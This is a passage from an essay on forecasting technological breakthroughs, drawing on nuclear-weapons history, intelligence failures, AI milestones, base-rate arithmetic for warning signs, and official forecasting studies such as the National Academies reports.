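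Flyorov sent his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, pages of calculations and a sketch of an experimental bomb. He got no reply, so he wrote to Stalin, warning that once the West had a bomb there would be no time to argue about who had abandoned the Soviet work. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*.

Flyorov's inference was right, but his letter probably mattered less than popular accounts suggest because the government had better evidence. Maslov (1941) had already argued in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* that a chain reaction was possible, based on published papers, most of them foreign. Leading Moscow scientists disagreed. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that the government took more interest after spies reported large British and American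 projects in 1941. According to the Wilson Center, both the spies and Stalin's own scientists prompted him to begin a small weapons programme in late 1942 or early 1943.

### People and purchases

Signs of a breakthrough can also appear outside scientific papers. John W. Campbell, who edited the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction*, later said he had guessed that something was going on in New Mexico because so many subscribers had changed their address to the same post office box in Santa Fe. If the story is true, those subscribers worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb.

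A drop in publishing by specialists helps predict a breakthrough only if it comes and goes. Specialists at the leading AI companies have published less for several years and through many releases, so their silence shows that the companies have secrets but indicates little about when any particular breakthrough will come.

Unusual purchases show that somebody is pursuing a goal, but people can easily mistake this for being close to it. In a letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939, which Szilard helped write, Einstein pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Early in 1940, the German chemical company IG Farben tried to buy Norway's whole stock of heavy water. Both were real signs of a German project, but Germany never came close to a bomb. Fear of a German bomb was one of the main reasons the Americans built theirs.

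A suspicious purchase can also have a different explanation. In 2001 Iraq tried to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. Most American intelligence agencies thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were better suited to rockets, and they were right. The official estimate of 2002 nevertheless concluded that Iraq had continued its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. American forces found no evidence of these programmes after the invasion (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026, *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*).

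A group's own progress is also a sign that its rivals may be close. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026) repeats an example from the military historian Michael Handel. During the Second World War, the Germans tested strips of metal foil that confuse radar, then stopped the work for fear that the British would hear of it and copy it. The British had developed the same thing and used it against them. Handel advised assuming that an enemy knows as much as you do, whereas the German physicists at Farm Hall had assumed that the Allies knew less than they did.

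### A success next door

Neural networks became good at classifying photographs first, then at playing Go, and later at predicting protein structures and the weather. The breakthrough in image recognition came in 2012, three years before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, so anyone following that field had time to consider whether neural networks could also succeed at Go.

The same sign has often misled people. The first fission bomb exploded in 1945, and by 1954 a Soviet power station was supplying electricity from fission. The first hydrogen bomb, which released energy by fusing light nuclei, was tested in 1952. Three years later Homi Bhabha, the physicist presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted controlled fusion power within two decades. More than seventy years later, no fusion power station supplies a grid. A power station has to manage fusion continuously or thousands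 of times an hour, whereas a bomb has to hold its fuel together for less than a millionth of a second.

In a more recent case, IBM's Watson beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM then applied it to cancer treatment. A cancer centre in Texas gave up on the system after spending about $62 million, and IBM sold much of its health business in 2022.

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay gives a reason for such disappointments. People don't know in advance how hard each task is, so the first impressive tasks that machines master tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. A success is therefore evidence about the task as well as the method. Deep Blue's win showed mainly that fast search was enough for chess. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo meant more because its methods were more general.

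One possible sign is how little a method has to change for a new problem. A Go board, like a photograph, is a grid on which local patterns matter, so image-recognition networks needed little change to work on Go. A method built for quiz questions, which have short, known answers, would need more change to recommend medical treatments, because doctors often disagree about which is best.

### Counting the alarms

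A sign that precedes most breakthroughs can still be a false alarm most of the times it appears, if few goals are near. Suppose that someone is watching 1,000 goals, of which 20 are near, and that a sign appears for 80 per cent of the near goals and 10 per cent of the others. It appears for 16 near goals and 98 others, so only 16 of the 114 alarms, or about 14 per cent, are right.

An alarm still raises the chance of a breakthrough from 2 per cent to 14, and the absence of one lowers it to under half a per cent. Whether to act on an alarm depends on what acting involves. If a physicist can check each alarm in a month, 114 months of work to find 16 breakthroughs is well worth it for a government, but the same odds would not justify invading a country.

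A watcher can reduce false alarms by waiting for more than one sign. The table assumes that the signs are independent and have the same error rates.

| Signs required | Near goals flagged, out of 20 | Other goals flagged, out of 980 | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Two | About 13 | About 10 | 57% |
| Three | About 10 | About 1 | 91% |

Waiting for three signs means missing half the breakthroughs. The last column is also too optimistic in practice, because signs often share a cause, as the missing papers and missing physicists of 1942 did. Anyone who counts such signs as independent will be far too confident.

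Nobody has measured how many breakthroughs had the sign beforehand (the 80 per cent) or how often it appears when no breakthrough follows (the 10 per cent). Historians look back from breakthroughs, so they collect evidence about the first figure and almost none about the second. If the second figure were 30 per cent, only about 5 per cent of alarms would be right.

Langan Riekhof and Lin warn that reports of a revolutionary discovery are hard to tell from error when they first appear, and they use two cases as examples. In 1982 Stanley Prusiner claimed that a protein without any DNA or RNA, which he called a prion, could transmit disease. In 1989 two chemists in Utah claimed to have produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Many specialists rejected both claims. Prusiner was right and won a Nobel Prize in 1997, but other laboratories could not reproduce cold fusion. Repeating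 the experiments settled both cases, though it took weeks for cold fusion and years for prions.

### Better questions

Some useful evidence is available only to people who ask for it. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, although they had all agreed on the phrase. Asking for a probability, as Rabi did with Fermi, reveals such differences before anyone acts on the estimate.

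A numerical forecast also needs a date and a clearly defined event, and even then the order of the questions can affect the answer. In the 2016 survey of AI researchers, one group gave a median of 44 years until machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Another group, asked about automating all occupations, gave 121 years. The second group had first estimated when four particular jobs would be automated, and then when a job they expected to be among the last would be. They may have given an even later date for all occupations just to be consistent with those answers.

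Asking which method a forecast assumes is useful because other people can check the answer. If someone had pressed Cherwell on fuel in the summer of 1943, he would have said that nobody could control the flow of gases in a liquid-fuel rocket. Lubbock had already done so at Shell and could have corrected him months earlier than he did. The question is less useful when nobody involved has heard of the decisive method.

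Asking specialists in both the new method and the field also helps, because they tend to make different mistakes. Before Hinton made his prediction about radiology, a radiologist could have listed the tasks in a working day, and Hinton could have said which ones a neural network would be able to do within five years.

At a conference, Yudkowsky heard a panel of well-known AI researchers agree that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them for the "least impressive accomplishment" that they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered, much more tentatively than before. One said that a robot would not be able to unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other chose Winograd schemas, puzzles in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs were scoring 50 to 60 per cent on these, and he was confident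 that they would not reach 80 or 90.

Yudkowsky concluded that the panel's longer forecasts did not come from any model of future progress. If people can rule out an advance within ten years, they should find it easy to name lesser advances they can rule out within two.

The argument has some force, but the question is hard because it asks for the least impressive feat that will still be impossible in two years. A geologist may be certain that a glacier won't reach a village within ten years and still hesitate to name the nearest spot it won't reach within two. The researchers became more cautious when they had to be specific, and their two answers were good forecasts, though two is a tiny sample. Robots could not reliably unload dishwashers two years later, and the best published score on the Winograd schemas was still about 70 per cent in early 2019, before passing 90 per cent late that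 year.

### Official warning systems

The American government has several times asked the National Academies, which advise it on science, how to avoid being surprised by new technologies. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a resulting study for the Defense Department and the Defense Intelligence Agency, noted that existing lists of threatening technologies came largely from Western, English-speaking experts, most of them over 40. It recommended a continually updated forecasting system with contributions from younger researchers, entrepreneurs and people abroad working in their own languages. The system would also cover "wild cards", ideas that are unlikely to succeed but would matter a great deal if they did.

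The committee warned against relying on consensus, since a technology is often disruptive because few experts expected it so soon. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed for the US Air Force after the Second World War, has this weakness. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own, usually over several rounds. Anonymity stops a forceful person from dominating, but the answers tend to converge. If nine specialists give a goal a 2 per cent chance and the tenth, who has seen the decisive result, gives it 60, the median is 2 per cent, so a forecaster who wants warning of breakthroughs should first find out what the tenth specialist knows.

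The National Research Council traces modern technology forecasting to *Toward New Horizons*, a 1945 report to the Army Air Forces by a committee led by Theodore von Kármán. Five years earlier, von Kármán had served on the committee that thought gas turbines were too heavy for aeroplanes.

In its 2026 study of the US Army, the National Academies concluded that the Army could only reduce the risk of technological surprise, whereas Handel had written in 1987 that such surprise could be averted. The study committee found "no substantive evidence" that the work of the Army's scientists was integrated with that of the staff who imagine future wars. It recommended closer links between the two groups and a shared record of ideas so that good ones do not get lost. It also proposed that the Army rehearse its response to a surprise, as it rehearses other operations.

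There is little evidence that such systems give earlier warning. The 2026 committee cites studies in which scenario planning, or working through several possible futures, reduced overconfidence and improved decisions, but these results don't measure how many breakthroughs the planners foresaw. The 2010 committee argued that a forecast should be judged mainly by whether it leads to useful action, because nobody can know beforehand whether it is accurate. This is reasonable for a single forecast, but a system that runs for ten years can be tested if its operators record every alarm and later count the false ones.

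The 2026 committee compares watching for technical advances to a smoke alarm that gives an organisation time to react. Yudkowsky argued that AI will never have such an alarm. In an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Of those who were alone, 75 per cent reported it, but only 10 per cent did when two actors beside them ignored it. Yudkowsky wrote that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets everyone leave without looking foolish. Signs of a coming breakthrough are more like the smoke, because someone can always explain them away. Rehearsals might help, since practice is another reason people obey fire alarms.

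### Knowing what but not when

Gwern Branwen, in *Timing Technology*, doubts that such signs are much use to the individuals who see them. He starts from Stewart Brand's 1980s book about the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Researchers there foresaw much of ordinary life in the following decades, including something like the smartphone, but their timing was usually off by several years, and other people made the fortunes. One industry analyst expected smartphones to take off in 2004 and was disappointed repeatedly before they did.

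People can also draw the wrong lesson from an early failure. Visitors to the 1964 World's Fair in New York could try a videophone, but the product did not sell, and people said this was because nobody wanted to be seen during a call. The machines were probably not good enough, since video calls became popular once phones could handle them well. Virtual reality had similar early failures. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Oculus, said that someone could have built his headset for about $500 in 2008, several years before he did, but "nobody was paying attention".

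Branwen's examples are mostly products, whose timing depends on customers and prices as well as on whether they work. His argument applies less directly to purely technical goals such as the Chicago reactor, which did not need a market, though Bhabha's forecast shows that people can badly misjudge the timing of those goals too.

He recommends that funders keep many projects going and return to old failures when conditions change. He compares this to Thompson sampling, a rule that chooses each option with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best. A funder who gives batteries a 70 per cent chance of being the best investment and fuel cells 30 per cent would choose fuel cells three times in ten, and would adjust the proportions as results came in. This suits a government or a large company that can make many small bets. An inventor who must stake everything on one launch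 date cannot spread the risk this way, even if the forecast is right about what will eventually work.
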